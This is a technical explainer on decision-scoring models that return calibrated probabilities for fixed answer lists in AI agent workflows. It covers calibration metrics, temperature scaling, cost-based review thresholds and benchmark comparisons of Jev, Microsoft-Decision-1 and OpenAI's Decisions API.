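# Calibrated decision-scoring models as control components in AI agent workflows

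## What a decision-scoring model returns and what calibration means

A decision-scoring model, or decision model for short, is an AI model that takes a description of a situation, a question and a fixed list of answers, and returns a probability for each answer. It does not write text. Developers use decision models for small choices inside larger programs, such as which department should get a message, whether a command is safe to run, or how urgent a complaint is. Many of these choices come up in AI agents, systems in which a language model carries out a task over many steps and calls other software. TypeSafe AI released Jev, a commercial decision model, on 15 September 2026 (Tang and Zheng, *Typed Decision Models*, 2026), and OpenAI and Microsoft followed in October.

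### One ticket, three questions

Imagine that a customer writes to a shop's help desk: "You charged me twice for my October order. I already wrote about this last week." The program that receives the ticket passes the text to a decision model as the *state*, the material for the model to assess, together with three questions. Which team should handle it: billing, account or technical? How severe is the problem, on a scale from 0 to 3? Is this a repeat contact? The reply might look like this:

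```
team       billing 0.93    account 0.05    technical 0.02
severity   0: 0.05    1: 0.20    2: 0.60    3: 0.15    expected level: 1.85
repeat     yes: 0.97
```

A few lines of ordinary code then act on it:

```
team, p = most_probable(reply.team)
if p >= 0.90:
    assign(ticket, team)
else:
    send_to_person(ticket)

set_priority(ticket, reply.severity.expected_level)

if reply.repeat >= 0.95:
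    attach_earlier_messages(ticket)
```

There are three types of question. A *choice* question asks which option applies, and its answer is the option with the highest probability. A *yes/no* question asks whether something is true and needs only one probability. A *score* question asks where the state falls on an ordered scale. *From Retrieval to Typed Decisions* (2026) defines the usual answer to a score question as the expected level, which is the sum of each level multiplied by its probability. Here that is 0 × 0.05 + 1 × 0.20 + 2 × 0.60 + 3 × 0.15 = 1.85. The expected level can mislead, because a ticket with its probability split evenly between 0 and 3 scores 1.5 and looks like a middling case, so careful code also checks the separate probabilities.

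TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* to Jev lists these three types (it calls the yes/no question a "noul"), and competing products have nearly the same ones. Srivastava (2026), in *Microsoft-Decision-1*, lists yes/no, multiple-choice and rating questions for Microsoft's model. Willison (2026), in *llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0*, finds OpenAI's interface very similar to Jev's. In his example, he asks whether a photograph of two pelicans contains any mammals and gets back a single line with a probability of 0.0.

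### How a language model yields the probabilities

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, with higher scores for tokens that would continue the text well. To write a sentence, a program turns these scores into probabilities, picks one token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again for each further token.

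A decision model needs only the first run. Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026) describe the steps for their own small model in *this-that-model-1.0*. The program writes the state and the questions as text, gives each option a one-token label, such as (A) or (B), and ends each question at a marked position where the answer would go. After that run, it reads only the allowed labels' scores at that position. It then converts the scores into shares with the softmax function, which raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. If billing, account and technical have scores of 5.0, 2.1 and 1.1, the powers are 148.4, 8.2 and 3.0, which add up to 159.6, and the shares are 0.93, 0.05 and 0.02.

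Other designs compute the scores differently but end with the same softmax. Laya, an open-weights model, places a marker in front of each option, and a small network turns the model's internal representation of each marker into a score. Because the same network scores every option, the caller can supply a different list of options each time.

The model can return only options on the list, so the calling program needs no code to interpret a rambling or malformed reply. The model also never adds its answers to its own input, so each answer depends on the ticket and the questions but not on the other answers, and one pass can answer all three questions. The shares sum to one even when no option fits, so a ticket about a lost parcel would still get shares for billing, account and technical. A "none of the above" option helps if the model has learned to use it. Cheng and colleagues add this option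 to some of their training questions and remove the correct answer only when "none of the above" should be chosen, so the option's presence doesn't reveal whether it is right.

### Calibration

The softmax makes the shares sum to one, but an answer with a share of 0.93 does not necessarily have a 93% chance of being right. A model is *calibrated* if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 90% of the answers given 0.9 are right. Suppose a team checks ten answers given 0.9 and finds seven right. The model was overconfident on those ten by 0.2, but the sample is small. A perfectly calibrated model would get seven or fewer right about 7% of the time, so the result is a reason to check more answers. If only seventy out of a hundred were right, that would show that the model is overconfident.

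Calibration is a property of groups of answers, which is the central point of *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom, 2026), an audit of Jev and Laya. A calibrated score of 0.93 on the double charge means that about 93 in a hundred answers with that score are correct, but it doesn't show whether the answer on this ticket is one of them.

Programmers also have to check which number their threshold uses, since products return different quantities under the name "confidence". The calibration of a top answer refers to its probability, which is 0.93 for the team question. Jev's confidence field rescales that probability, p, so that an even split among k options counts as zero. The formula is (k × p − 1) / (k − 1), which gives 0.895. Laya's confidence field depends on how spread out the whole distribution is, and gives 0.73. A rule that accepts anything at 0.9 or above would pass the ticket if it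 used the probability, but stop it if it used either confidence field.

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) summarizes the gaps across a test set in one number. The tester sorts the answers into bins by stated probability, finds the gap in each bin between the average probability and the share of answers that were right, and averages these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. The ten answers at 0.9, seven of them right, have a gap of 0.2. If the test set also holds ninety answers at 0.6, 54 of them right, the gap there is zero and the ECE is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. *Beveridge* (2026), a paper on a family of open-weight decision models, gives an example in which a bin with 40% of the answers, an average probability of 0.95 and 90% right also contributes 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02. But if a program acts only on answers at 0.9 or above, 30% of its automatic actions are wrong in the first case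 and 10% in the second.

All such figures depend on knowing which answers were right. Sharma, Duncan and colleagues (2026) built the benchmark *TypedBench* so that every label follows from a written rule. In one ticket, an angry customer with an enterprise contract wants a new email address on an account that still works. The rule adds one point for a request that blocks nothing, one for the anger and one for the contract, which gives priority 3. Because small samples inflate the ECE, the researchers also compare each measured error with the error that a perfectly calibrated model would show by chance. For ten answers at 0.9 confidence, that chance level is about 0.07, so a measured error of 0.2 is roughly three times as high.

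The *Brier score* needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and lower is better. A right answer at 0.9 adds 0.01 and a wrong one 0.81, so the ten answers score (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.25. Had the model returned 0.7 each time, the score would have been 0.21, the lowest that any single repeated number can reach here. Returning 0.5 each time would also have scored 0.25, so the overconfidence has cancelled the whole benefit of being right more often than not. (Some papers, Brom's among them, add up the squared distances over all options, which doubles the figure for a yes/no question.)

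Statisticians call such a score strictly proper, meaning that only the true probability gives the best expected result. Developers therefore train on scores of this kind. Cheng and colleagues combine the Brier score with cross-entropy, the usual training loss for language models. Cross-entropy is also strictly proper, but it grows without limit as the probability assigned to a wrong answer approaches 1. Brom cautions that being strictly proper is a property of the training objective and does not guarantee that the trained model will be calibrated on new data.

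### Why calibration is not enough

A scorer can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless. If one ticket in five is a repeat contact and a scorer returns 0.2 for every ticket, its calibration error is zero, because 20% of the tickets given 0.2 are repeats. But no threshold can separate the repeats from the other tickets. The scorer lacks *discrimination*, the ability to separate cases where the answer is yes from cases where it is no. The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which equals the probability that a randomly drawn yes case gets a higher score than a randomly drawn no case, with ties counting half. The constant scorer has an AUROC of 0.5, the same as random guessing.

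A scorer can also separate the two groups perfectly but be poorly calibrated. If it gives every repeat contact 0.60 and everything else 0.55, the scores are badly wrong for both groups. The last row below shows a more useful scorer, which gives a fifth of the tickets 0.80 and the rest 0.05, and is calibrated at both values.

| Scorer for "is this a repeat contact?" | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
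|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 for every ticket | 0 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| 0.60 for repeats, 0.55 for the rest | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| 0.80 for a fifth of tickets, 0.05 for the rest | 0 | 0.88 | 0.07 |

The Brier score ranks the useless constant scorer ahead of the perfect separator because it penalizes poor calibration as well as poor separation, and the second scorer's numbers are so badly calibrated. A developer with labelled tickets could still use the second scorer as it is, with a threshold of 0.57. A developer who wants to derive the threshold from costs would need the scores recalibrated first.

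### Temperature scaling

Recalibration is such a repair: it adjusts a model's probabilities with a small set of labelled cases and leaves the model itself alone. The standard method, temperature scaling, divides every score by a number T before the softmax:

```
p_j = exp(z_j / T) / Σ_k exp(z_k / T)
```

Here z_j is the score of option j, and the sum runs over all the options. A T above 1 makes the probabilities more equal, and a T below 1 makes them less equal. At T = 2, the ticket's 0.93, 0.05 and 0.02 become 0.73, 0.17 and 0.10. At T = 0.5, billing rises to 0.997. To choose T, a developer runs the finished model on labelled cases that it did not train on and takes the value with the lowest negative log-likelihood, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability given to the correct answer. *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (2026), a controlled comparison of decision models, sets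 aside every fifth row of its validation data to fit four temperatures per model, one general and one for each question type.

Fitting a temperature can greatly reduce calibration error when a model is consistently overconfident. In *Narrow Decision Models* (2026), fitted temperatures cut the expected calibration error (ECE) on choice questions from 0.188 to 0.033. Average confidence on those questions fell from 0.865 to 0.698, close to the accuracy of 0.678. On yes/no questions, however, ECE rose from 0.012 to 0.030. The temperatures were fitted on synthetic questions, and they made the probabilities worse on public datasets.

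Temperature scaling has other limits that follow from its formula. Dividing by T never changes which option ranks first, so accuracy stays the same. On yes/no questions, the order of the cases also stays the same, and so does the AUROC. Yes/no probabilities can move toward or away from 0.5 but never across it, so no temperature can fix the scorer that gives 0.55 to tickets that are not repeats. A single temperature also can't correct opposite errors. If answers at 0.9 are right 80% of the time on emails and always right on web forms, with equal numbers of each, the pooled accuracy is 90%. That matches the stated probability, so the fit leaves T at 1. *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* notes this limit for sources that share a question type. Rounding can also prevent correction. Jev returns probabilities to two decimals, and in Brom's test about three quarters of its answers gave exactly 1.00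 to one option. The other options then get zero, which no temperature can change.

### From costs to a threshold

The 0.90 in the ticket code is in effect a claim about money. Let a wrong automatic action cost 60 dollars and a review by a person cost 2, and let p be the probability that the model's answer is right. Acting on the answer costs (1 − p) × 60 dollars on average, and review costs 2. Acting is cheaper when

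```
(1 − p) × 60 < 2,   that is,   p > 1 − 2/60 ≈ 0.967
```

At a probability of 0.93, assigning the double-charge ticket automatically would cost 4.20 dollars on average, more than the 2 dollars for a review, so the ticket should go to a person. The code's threshold of 0.90 would be correct if a misrouted ticket cost 20 dollars, ten times as much as a review. More generally, Brom proves that if the probabilities of the top answers are calibrated, accepting an answer whenever its probability p exceeds 1 − (cost of review / cost of error) has the lowest expected cost of any rule that uses only that probability. Brom also advises against tuning the temperature directly for low cost, because that distorts the probability the formula needs.

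The derivation assumes the reviewer never makes mistakes. If the reviewer makes the same 60-dollar mistake in 1% of cases, the expected cost of review rises to 2.60 dollars per ticket, and the threshold drops to about 0.957.

Miscalibrated probabilities can make the rule worse than no rule. If answers scored above 0.967 are actually right 94% of the time, each one costs 3.60 dollars on average, and reviewing them all would be cheaper. Underconfidence can also raise costs. Sharma and colleagues had models set ticket priorities under a cost table in which rating a ticket one level too low cost 2 and one level too high cost 1. Taking Jev's most probable answer cost 1,080 per 10,000 decisions. The textbook rule of choosing the level with the lowest expected cost raised this to 2,300, because Jev gave too much probability to the level above and the rule moved tickets that were already correct.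 For a weaker open model, which had more errors to correct, the same rule cut the cost from 8,980 to 5,000.

How much calibration does a cost rule need? Full calibration requires a match at every stated value, and when there are many possible outcomes the data needed to achieve it grow exponentially with their number. Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, show that a much weaker condition is enough for a cautious decision maker. The condition is *decision calibration*, and it asks for one match per action. Among all the answers that the rule would act on, here those above 0.967, the average stated probability must equal the share that are right. The same must hold among all the answers that it would send to review. In symbols, for every action a,

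```
E[ 1{f(X) ∈ R_a} × (Y − f(X)) ] = 0
```

where f(X) is the forecast, Y is the outcome, and R_a is the set of forecasts for which a is the best action. Their decision maker knows only that this condition holds and prepares for the worst state of affairs compatible with it. The theorem is that such a person can do no better than to take each forecast at face value and choose the best action for it.

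That guarantee covers the worst case, and the policy can still cost more than necessary in some actual cases. Suppose half the automatic answers have a forecast of 0.97 and are right 96% of the time, while the other half have a forecast of 0.99 and are always right. The average forecast and the share of right answers are both 0.98, so this action passes the test. But the answers at 0.97 cost 2.40 dollars each on average, and anyone who knew the finer breakdown would send them to review. For someone who knows only the group averages, no other policy has a better worst case.

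If the decision maker knows only that the forecasts are right on average over all cases, the cautious rule ignores the individual forecasts and treats every case alike. With 90% of answers right overall, acting costs 6 dollars per ticket, so the rule sends every ticket to a person.

Since the costs determine the groups, a change in costs requires a new check. A model that passes at 0.967 may fail at 0.90. The check also requires labelled cases. By a bound that Brom gives, even a model that makes no errors needs at least 58 accepted cases to support a claim of 95% accuracy, and 298 to support a claim of 99%. The theorem also assumes that the decision maker cares about average cost, which is not true of a company that a single large error could ruin.

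### Errors over twenty steps

Errors also accumulate over the twenty consecutive decisions that Srivastava uses to illustrate delay. If twenty independent steps are each right 98% of the time, all of them are right with probability 0.98^20, or about 67%, so about one task in three contains a mistake. For nine tasks in ten to be free of mistakes, each step would have to be right about 99.5% of the time.

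Steps in a real workflow are seldom independent. The share of tasks completed without an error can be as high as 98%, if the errors all fall on the same difficult tasks, or as low as 60%, if no two errors fall on the same task. Each step can be well calibrated in either case. An early mistake can also put later steps in situations where nobody measured the 98% accuracy, such as when a ticket is in the wrong team's queue and the next question is about that team's procedures. Tang and Zheng therefore call per-step accuracy a weak proxy for end-to-end success.

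If twenty independent steps each just clear the threshold of 0.967, all twenty will be right in only about half of tasks. When one wrong step spoils the work that follows it, the cost rule has to count that work as part of the cost of the error. If this raises the cost from 60 to 200 dollars, the threshold rises from 0.967 to 0.99.

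## Microsoft-Decision-1 and the case for a second kind of model

Delays add up over consecutive steps, just as errors do. When Microsoft released Microsoft-Decision-1 on 9 October 2026, Srivastava, a vice president in the office of the company's chief technology officer, gave the example of a task with 20 decisions that must be made one after another. An extra 100 milliseconds per decision makes the task two seconds longer.

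Srivastava argues that text-writing models are a poor fit for these decisions. Developers design large language models (LLMs) to write text or reason through complex problems, but an agent choosing a queue or a tool needs only an answer that the surrounding program can act on. Nopanen (2026), in *Microsoft-Decision-1 available in Microsoft Foundry*, compares using a general LLM for such choices to hiring a novelist to sort the mail, which works but is slow and expensive. Microsoft (2026), in *Introducing Microsoft-Decision-1.1*, adds that a single agent's workflow can contain hundreds of these decisions, and proposes using a decision model to determine what should happen next and a generative model for reasoning, explaining and writing.

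The share of time this saves depends on how much of the task consists of decisions. Suppose an agent makes 20 decisions and an LLM takes three seconds for each, a minute in total. If the agent's other work, such as searching and writing, also takes a minute, cutting each decision to 0.1 seconds shortens the task from 120 seconds to 62. If the other work takes ten minutes, the same change saves only 9%. The argument is strongest for voice assistants, where a one-second pause is noticeable, and for sorting large numbers of documents, where the program does little besides make decisions.

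### From Jev to Microsoft in four weeks

Microsoft entered the market less than four weeks after TypeSafe AI opened it in mid-September with Jev. Almeida (2026), in *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, calls Jev a "System One" model, after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's name for fast, intuitive thinking. Almeida founded TypeSafe after working at OpenAI on methods for making language models follow instructions. He claims that Jev matches existing LLMs on tasks that need only quick judgment and is about a hundred times faster and more efficient. He gives response times of 70 to 500 milliseconds for Jev and 3 to 329 seconds for frontier models, the most capable LLMs. Jev costs $0.042 per million input tokens, and output is free.

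Almeida also explains why a probability matters for automation. If a model is right 95% of the time but gives no sign of when it is wrong, a company still has to check every answer. A useful confidence score would let the company check only the doubtful cases.

He also claims that Jev can't hallucinate, which is true only in the narrow sense that it can't return an answer that is missing from the list. It can still pick the wrong answer from the list and give it a high probability. The claim about matching LLMs is harder to check. Tang and Zheng found that TypeSafe published no results on public benchmarks and instead compared Jev with the average answer of two frontier models. Such a test counts Jev as correct when it makes the same mistake as both models, and as wrong when it alone is right.

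TypeSafe calls its training method Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions (RLCD). In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. Developers usually reward LLMs for responses that human raters prefer, or for results a program can verify, such as the solution to a mathematics problem. Almeida says RLCD instead optimizes for decisions with honest probabilities. A strictly proper score such as the Brier score would be a natural reward, but TypeSafe has not published the reward, the training data or the architecture.

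Competitors copied the interface within weeks. Liquid AI released d1, a model that accepts requests in Jev's format, and then a version with open weights. Independent developers produced dozens of open reproductions. OpenAI announced its Decisions API at DevDay, its developer conference, offered it first as a public beta and made it generally available on 22 October. OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) makes nearly the same case as Srivastava: applications make many small decisions that are each simple, but their delay and cost add up.

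OpenAI built its Decisions API with GPT-6 Luna, one of its text-writing models. According to *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a developer can supply text, images or structured data and ask up to 400 questions in one request, twice the limit in the beta. Input costs $0.10 per million tokens, more than twice Jev's price, and output is free. Input that the service has already processed and stored costs a tenth as much.

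The customer reports released with the model are favourable but provide limited evidence. Box, which stores and manages business documents, chose routes for certificates of insurance about five times faster with the same accuracy, but it tested only 30 cases. Even with no errors in that sample, the true error rate could still be nearly 10%. Speak, a language-learning company, cut the time to its voice tutor's next action from 1.4 to 0.13 seconds. That figure is easier to accept because it measures only delay.

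### How Microsoft built the model and how programs call it

Microsoft started from Qwen3.5-9B, an LLM with about nine billion parameters that Alibaba had released with open weights. Microsoft post-trained it, which means training a finished model further for a narrower purpose, in this case scoring a list of answers in a single pass. According to *Microsoft, Jev 호환 API의 결정 모델 Microsoft-Decision-1 출시* (PyTorchKR, 2026), an account on a Korean developer forum that draws on the model card, Microsoft trained the model on public datasets and synthetic data it generated itself, and used no customer data. Microsoft does not release the finished model's weights.

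A request has three parts: the name of the customer's deployment, the state and the questions. For the double-charge ticket, it could look like this:

```
{
  "model": "helpdesk-decisions",
  "state": "You charged me twice for my October order. ...",
  "questions": {
    "team": {
      "type": "choice",
      "instructions": "Who should deal with this customer's message?",
      "criteria": {
        "billing": "Payments, double charges and money back",
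        "account": "Logins and personal details",
        "technical": "Errors and outages"
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The "criteria" entries are the permitted answers, each with a short definition. The reply lists each answer under the name the developer chose for the question, here "team". Microsoft kept TypeSafe's names for the question types, including "noul" for yes/no, and the last part of its web address, "systemone". For score questions, Microsoft recommends in its documentation using the result to rank cases or compare them with a threshold, and advises against reading it as an absolute grade.

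The first version accepts only text. Its context length, the most text it can take in at once, is 32,768 tokens, or roughly 25,000 English words. At launch, it cost $0.042 per million input tokens and output was free, the same pricing as Jev.

*Microsoft's new model helps AI agents judge their next move* (Pogorelec, 2026) lists the five problems that Microsoft says it had to solve: speed, performance across tasks, robustness, calibration and safety. A caller can invent any question and any list of answers, so the model has to perform well on tasks that its developers never saw. It also has to be robust because two programmers will word the same question differently. Despite its own calibration work, Microsoft advises developers who use the model to test both the model and their thresholds on examples from their intended use.

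Microsoft-Decision-1 has been generally available in Microsoft Foundry, the company's platform for building AI applications, since the October launch, as both Pogorelec and PyTorchKR report. Reports differ on whether it is a preview or a finished product, but the previews are separate features that use the model. Kim and Qardahji's *Microsoft-Decision-1 as a judge in Foundry Evaluations* (2026) announced one that grades the output of other models. Microsoft's *Announcing Decision APIs as actions in Azure Logic Apps* (2026) introduced another, which adds yes/no, choice and score questions to a tool for automating workflows. Microsoft also sells its competitor's product. Its *Azure OpenAI Decisions API* (2026) announced that product's general availability in Foundry on 23 October.

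### Microsoft's figures

At launch, Microsoft reported that Microsoft-Decision-1 had the highest accuracy in a comparison on 36 benchmarks with 147,137 questions. Microsoft had kept all of these benchmarks out of the training data. The announcement originally gave no result for Jev, the best-known competitor, but Microsoft later added Jev to the accuracy and calibration comparisons. PyTorchKR reports the resulting average accuracy as 83.5% for Microsoft-Decision-1 and 82.3% for Jev 1.13.0. The comparison also included OpenAI's product and five open-weight decision models.

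With so many questions, random variation in individual answers hardly affects the averages. Microsoft's choice of benchmarks matters more. If the gap between the two models varies across benchmarks with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, the average gap over 36 benchmarks has a standard error of 6/√36, or 1 point. A lead of 1.2 points could then easily vanish with a different set of 36 benchmarks.

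Microsoft-Decision-1 came third on calibration, with a score of 92.2. This ranking is irrelevant if a program always takes the most probable answer, but it could matter more than first place on accuracy if the program acts only on answers above a probability threshold and sends the rest to a person.

The speed claim also changed. On 9 October, Srivastava described the model as 4.5 times faster than the runner-up, Quyet-1.0-Large. Pogorelec reports that by 12 October, the runner-up in Microsoft's comparison was H2O-Lightning-4B v1.1, and the model was 2.5 times faster than it. The later figure is the one to use. In both versions, the model is about 35 times faster than GPT-6 Sol, a text-writing model from OpenAI. In its note on the edit, Microsoft mentions accuracy and calibration but not speed, so the claim that the model is the fastest should not be read as meaning it is faster than Jev.

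Microsoft has also tried the model internally on Xbox feedback, incident response, Copilot's answers and experiment planning in Microsoft Discovery, and reports large speed gains in each case.

Version 1.1 followed on 18 November, 40 days after the first. In October, Srivastava had named models from Microsoft AI and OpenAI as future starting points, but version 1.1 uses Google's Gemma 4 26B A4. Judging by its name, this model has 26 billion parameters and uses about 4 billion for each token. Qwen3.5-9B uses all nine billion of its parameters, so the new base needs less than half as much arithmetic per token although it is almost three times as large. This is consistent with Microsoft's statement that version 1.1 is more than twice as fast, although the custom inference engine the company wrote to run the model may also contribute.

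The new version accepts images, so a program can route a request based on a screenshot. Microsoft reports an average accuracy of 78.8% on 102 benchmarks with more than 385,000 questions, and first place in seven of nine capability categories. The average is lower than October's 83.5%, but the two figures come from different sets of benchmarks, so they don't show that the model got worse. Microsoft also reports better calibration. The standard price stayed at $0.042, and processing only within the European Union costs $0.050.

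### Outside rankings

Benchmark Heaven's *Jev-class decision models* (2026) presents JevBench, a benchmark that the website built and runs. The version of 20 September tested 21 systems on 534 decisions: 72 easy ones, 96 standard ones, 146 in which the system judged an answer, and 220 hard ones. Each system received scores from 0 to 100 for intelligence, calibration, speed and cost. The overall score was the geometric mean of the four (the fourth root of their product), so one low score lowers it sharply.

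Jev came first with 75.4. GPT-5.6 Luna, an ordinary LLM set to low reasoning effort, did better on intelligence (97 against 90) and calibration (90 against 83), but finished eleventh because it cost six times as much per decision. The overall score therefore measures value for money, unlike Microsoft's average, which measures accuracy.

Microsoft's model entered later. PyTorchKR reports that the 10 October ranking covered 14 commercially hosted decision models that stayed within limits on cost and delay. Microsoft-Decision-1 placed seventh with a capability score of 70.8, compared with 77.1 for Jev and 73.5 for OpenAI's product. If this test was about as large as September's, chance alone could explain the gap to OpenAI's product, but probably not the gap to Jev.

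A third comparison comes from a Microsoft employee, who tested decision models as routers for Work IQ, a set of tools that lets agents search a company's mail, meetings and files. *Hypercharging Work IQ with Decision APIs* (2026) describes this as a personal experiment. The three tests rank Jev and Microsoft's model differently:

| Test | Who ran it | Microsoft-Decision-1 | Jev |
|---|---|---|---|
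| 36 benchmarks, average accuracy | Microsoft | 83.5% | 82.3% |
| JevBench, 10 October, capability score | Benchmark Heaven | 70.8 | 77.1 |
| Work IQ, first set of routing questions | a Microsoft employee | 128 of 134 | 131 of 134 |
| Work IQ, second set | the same employee | 92 of 102 | 91 of 102 |

The Work IQ results are too close to separate the models. Even if the two models differed only on the three questions in the first set, one of them would win all three by chance a quarter of the time. Microsoft's claim of first place thus holds for the benchmarks it chose, but the only outside ranking of the three puts Jev clearly ahead.

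Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, published the second version of its Decision Index on 8 November. Artificial Analysis (2026) scores each answer with a formula that combines correctness and calibration:

```
score = 50 × (1 + c − (p − c)²)
```

Here p is the probability that the model gave to its chosen answer, and c is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. At a probability of 0.9, a right answer scores 99.5 points and a wrong one scores 9.5. At 0.6, the scores are 92 and 32. The average score over a test equals 50 × (1 + accuracy − Brier score).

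The squared term reflects the average cost of relying on the model's probability to decide when to act. If an error costs 1 and a review costs 1 − t, the cost rule gives t as the correct threshold. Acting on a wrong answer then costs t more than reviewing it, and reviewing a right answer wastes 1 − t. Averaged over all values of t between 0 and 1, a program that follows the model's probability loses exactly half of (p − c)². The index therefore favors models whose probabilities are useful at many different thresholds. But it weights every threshold equally, while a company that acts only above 0.967 cares about a small part of that range. Two models with equal scores could perform very differently there.

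Good calibration can also offset low accuracy in the formula. On one test, Clef gets 36% of cases right with a Brier score of 0.27, and Celeris-1.1 Decision gets 24% right with a Brier score of 0.15, so both score 54.5 overall.

That test, AA-Paperclip, makes up 30% of the index. It consists of 1,500 private documents, such as résumés, receipts and invoices, with 15 questions each. A model passes a document only if all 15 answers are right. Another 15% of the index measures whether a model changes its answer when the testers reorder the options or reword the question. The rest consists of difficult knowledge questions with an option to decline, questions about when to call a tool, and a benchmark that TypeSafe designed.

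The three leading decision models are Drex Max v1.1 and GLiDE v1.2, with 73 points each, and Mammoth 27B, with 72. Microsoft-Decision-1 is not among them, though the ranking appeared ten days before its version 1.1. Two LLMs at their highest reasoning settings, Claude Haiku 5.5 with 77 points and GPT-6 Luna with 76, score higher than any decision model.

On AA-Paperclip, Drex Max gets 97% of the individual answers right and Claude Haiku 99%, but Drex Max passes only 63% of the documents and Claude Haiku 92%. If fifteen independent answers each had a 97% chance of being right, the chance that all of them were right would be 0.97^15, which is also about 63%. A developer who needs a whole chain of decisions to be right may reasonably pay for the slower model.

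### Ancestors and matched comparisons

Srivastava calls decision models an "important new category in AI". The architecture of Microsoft's model offers little support for this, since both versions started as ordinary LLMs. OpenAI's product is even closer to a text-writing model, because Microsoft's *Use the Azure OpenAI Decisions API* (2026) states that GPT-6 Luna evaluates the inputs. TypeSafe does claim a new architecture and says that Jev is not an LLM, but outsiders can't verify this without access to the model.

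The method of reading off probabilities is also older than Jev. Tang and Zheng trace its parts to several lines of research. In pattern-exploiting training, researchers turned classification into filling a blank with one of a few permitted words. GPT-3 made it common to compare the probabilities of candidate answers without further training. Rerankers, which sort search results, are another precedent. One of them, monoT5, takes a query and a document and compares its probabilities for the words "true" and "false". Some small classifiers already accepted a new list of labels with each request, and programs passed uncertain cases to a stronger model or a person long before September 2026.

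Constrained decoding already guaranteed valid answers from text-writing models. The software blocks every token that would break the required format, so a model with three permitted answers can write only one of them. A decision model differs mainly in returning a probability for each of the three. According to Tang and Zheng, the new products mainly package these older parts in a single interface.

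The typed output, meaning a probability for each listed answer, might also make a model more accurate. To test this, researchers have to compare it with the label probabilities of an ordinary language model, but few have done so. Tang and Zheng reviewed 28 papers from the first nine days after Jev's release. Of the 27 that evaluate a model, only five clearly include this comparison. Most of the others compare a decision model with an LLM that writes its answer as text and sometimes writes a probability as well. A written "90%" can differ from the probability the LLM assigns to the answer's token. TypeSafe's comparison software also asks LLMs to write out their probabilities.

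Ren and colleagues ran the most controlled of the five comparisons, on detecting scam calls. They trained one version of Qwen3-4B to write its answer and another as a decision model. They then read the probabilities of the answer labels from the first version. This text-writing version reached an AUROC of 0.950, and a decision model from a single training run reached 0.972. Combining three such runs gave 0.974, which was not a statistically significant difference from 0.950. After temperature scaling, the text-writing version and the single-run decision model both had a calibration error of 0.050.

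This result does not rule out a real advantage. An AUROC of 0.950 means the model puts 5% of yes/no pairs in the wrong order, and 0.972 means 2.8%. That would be a considerable improvement if it held up in a larger test.

Yu and Yao compared two versions of a model that answers questions about images. One had a dedicated output layer for decisions, and the other used the ordinary language-model output. Both had the same base model, data and training budget, and both averaged 0.761 accuracy. A dedicated layer with a fixed number of slots, trained on questions with at most four options, did much worse on questions with eight. Yu and Yao used the ordinary output in their system.

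In a third comparison, Zhou and colleagues kept a model's weights fixed and found that choosing by option probabilities always gave the same answer as written text when the written answer was valid. The typed output helped only when the model would otherwise have written an answer outside the list. Preventing those answers can produce a small gain, but constrained decoding prevents them too.

Tang and Zheng conclude that typed output has not by itself shown an accuracy advantage, and that the base model and task training seem to matter more. JevBench results offer some support from outside the papers. SemIf, which placed second in September, was an unmodified Qwen3.5-4B with no decision training; a program reads the probabilities it assigns to the option letters. It scored 74.7 overall to Jev's 75.4. Jev led by 90 to 86 on intelligence and by 83 to 73 on calibration. Decision training might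 therefore improve the probabilities more than the answers, but the two systems differ in too many other ways for this comparison to settle the question.

The training method, RLCD, has had only one small test. An outside group used its own approximation of RLCD to train a model with 0.6 billion parameters, which gained about eight points on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that weights all categories equally. Larger models without this training still did better.

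All this evidence predates Microsoft-Decision-1, and the matched comparisons concern open models because researchers can't examine Jev's internals. To separate the possible causes, Tang and Zheng propose comparing open models of equal cost under three conditions: no task training, ordinary training with answers read from label probabilities, and training aimed at calibration. For Microsoft's model, the natural comparison would be Qwen3.5-9B trained on the same data and using its ordinary output.

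### Speed, price and a ready interface

If a decision model is as accurate as an LLM on simple questions, its lower delay and cost are reason enough to use it. In the papers that Tang and Zheng reviewed, Jev usually answered in 0.15 to 0.45 seconds, and several papers found it tens to hundreds of times cheaper than frontier models. In the Decision Index, GPT-6 Luna at its highest reasoning setting beats Drex Max by about three points, but costs 15 times as much ($1,530 against $102 per million tasks) and takes about 40 times as long (11.34 seconds against 0.275).

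Most of this gap comes from the reasoning text that an LLM writes before it answers. A decision in JevBench takes about 950 input tokens, so a thousand decisions cost 4 cents at Jev's price. The cheapest LLMs in Almeida's comparison charge $0.20 per million input tokens and about five times as much for output. With a ten-token answer, a thousand decisions cost 20 cents, of which only one cent is for output. If the model first writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning for each decision, the price rises to $1.20, or 30 times Jev's. Free output therefore saves a great deal only when compared with an LLM that reasons first, and that reasoning also improves the LLM's answers on hard questions.

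The same holds for speed. Zhou and colleagues found that reading option probabilities was 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast as letting the model write freely. The advantage shrank to 3% when the model could write only a single permitted token. OpenAI advertises its Decisions API as up to ten times faster than GPT-6 Luna through the ordinary interface.

Batching several questions about the same material can bring a larger gain. In Yu and Yao's system, the model processes an image once and answers 32 questions about it together, which cuts the time per question by a factor of 8.9 compared with asking them one at a time. But the system is slower with a single question. Tang and Zheng point out that developers could apply the same technique to an ordinary LLM whose label probabilities they read.

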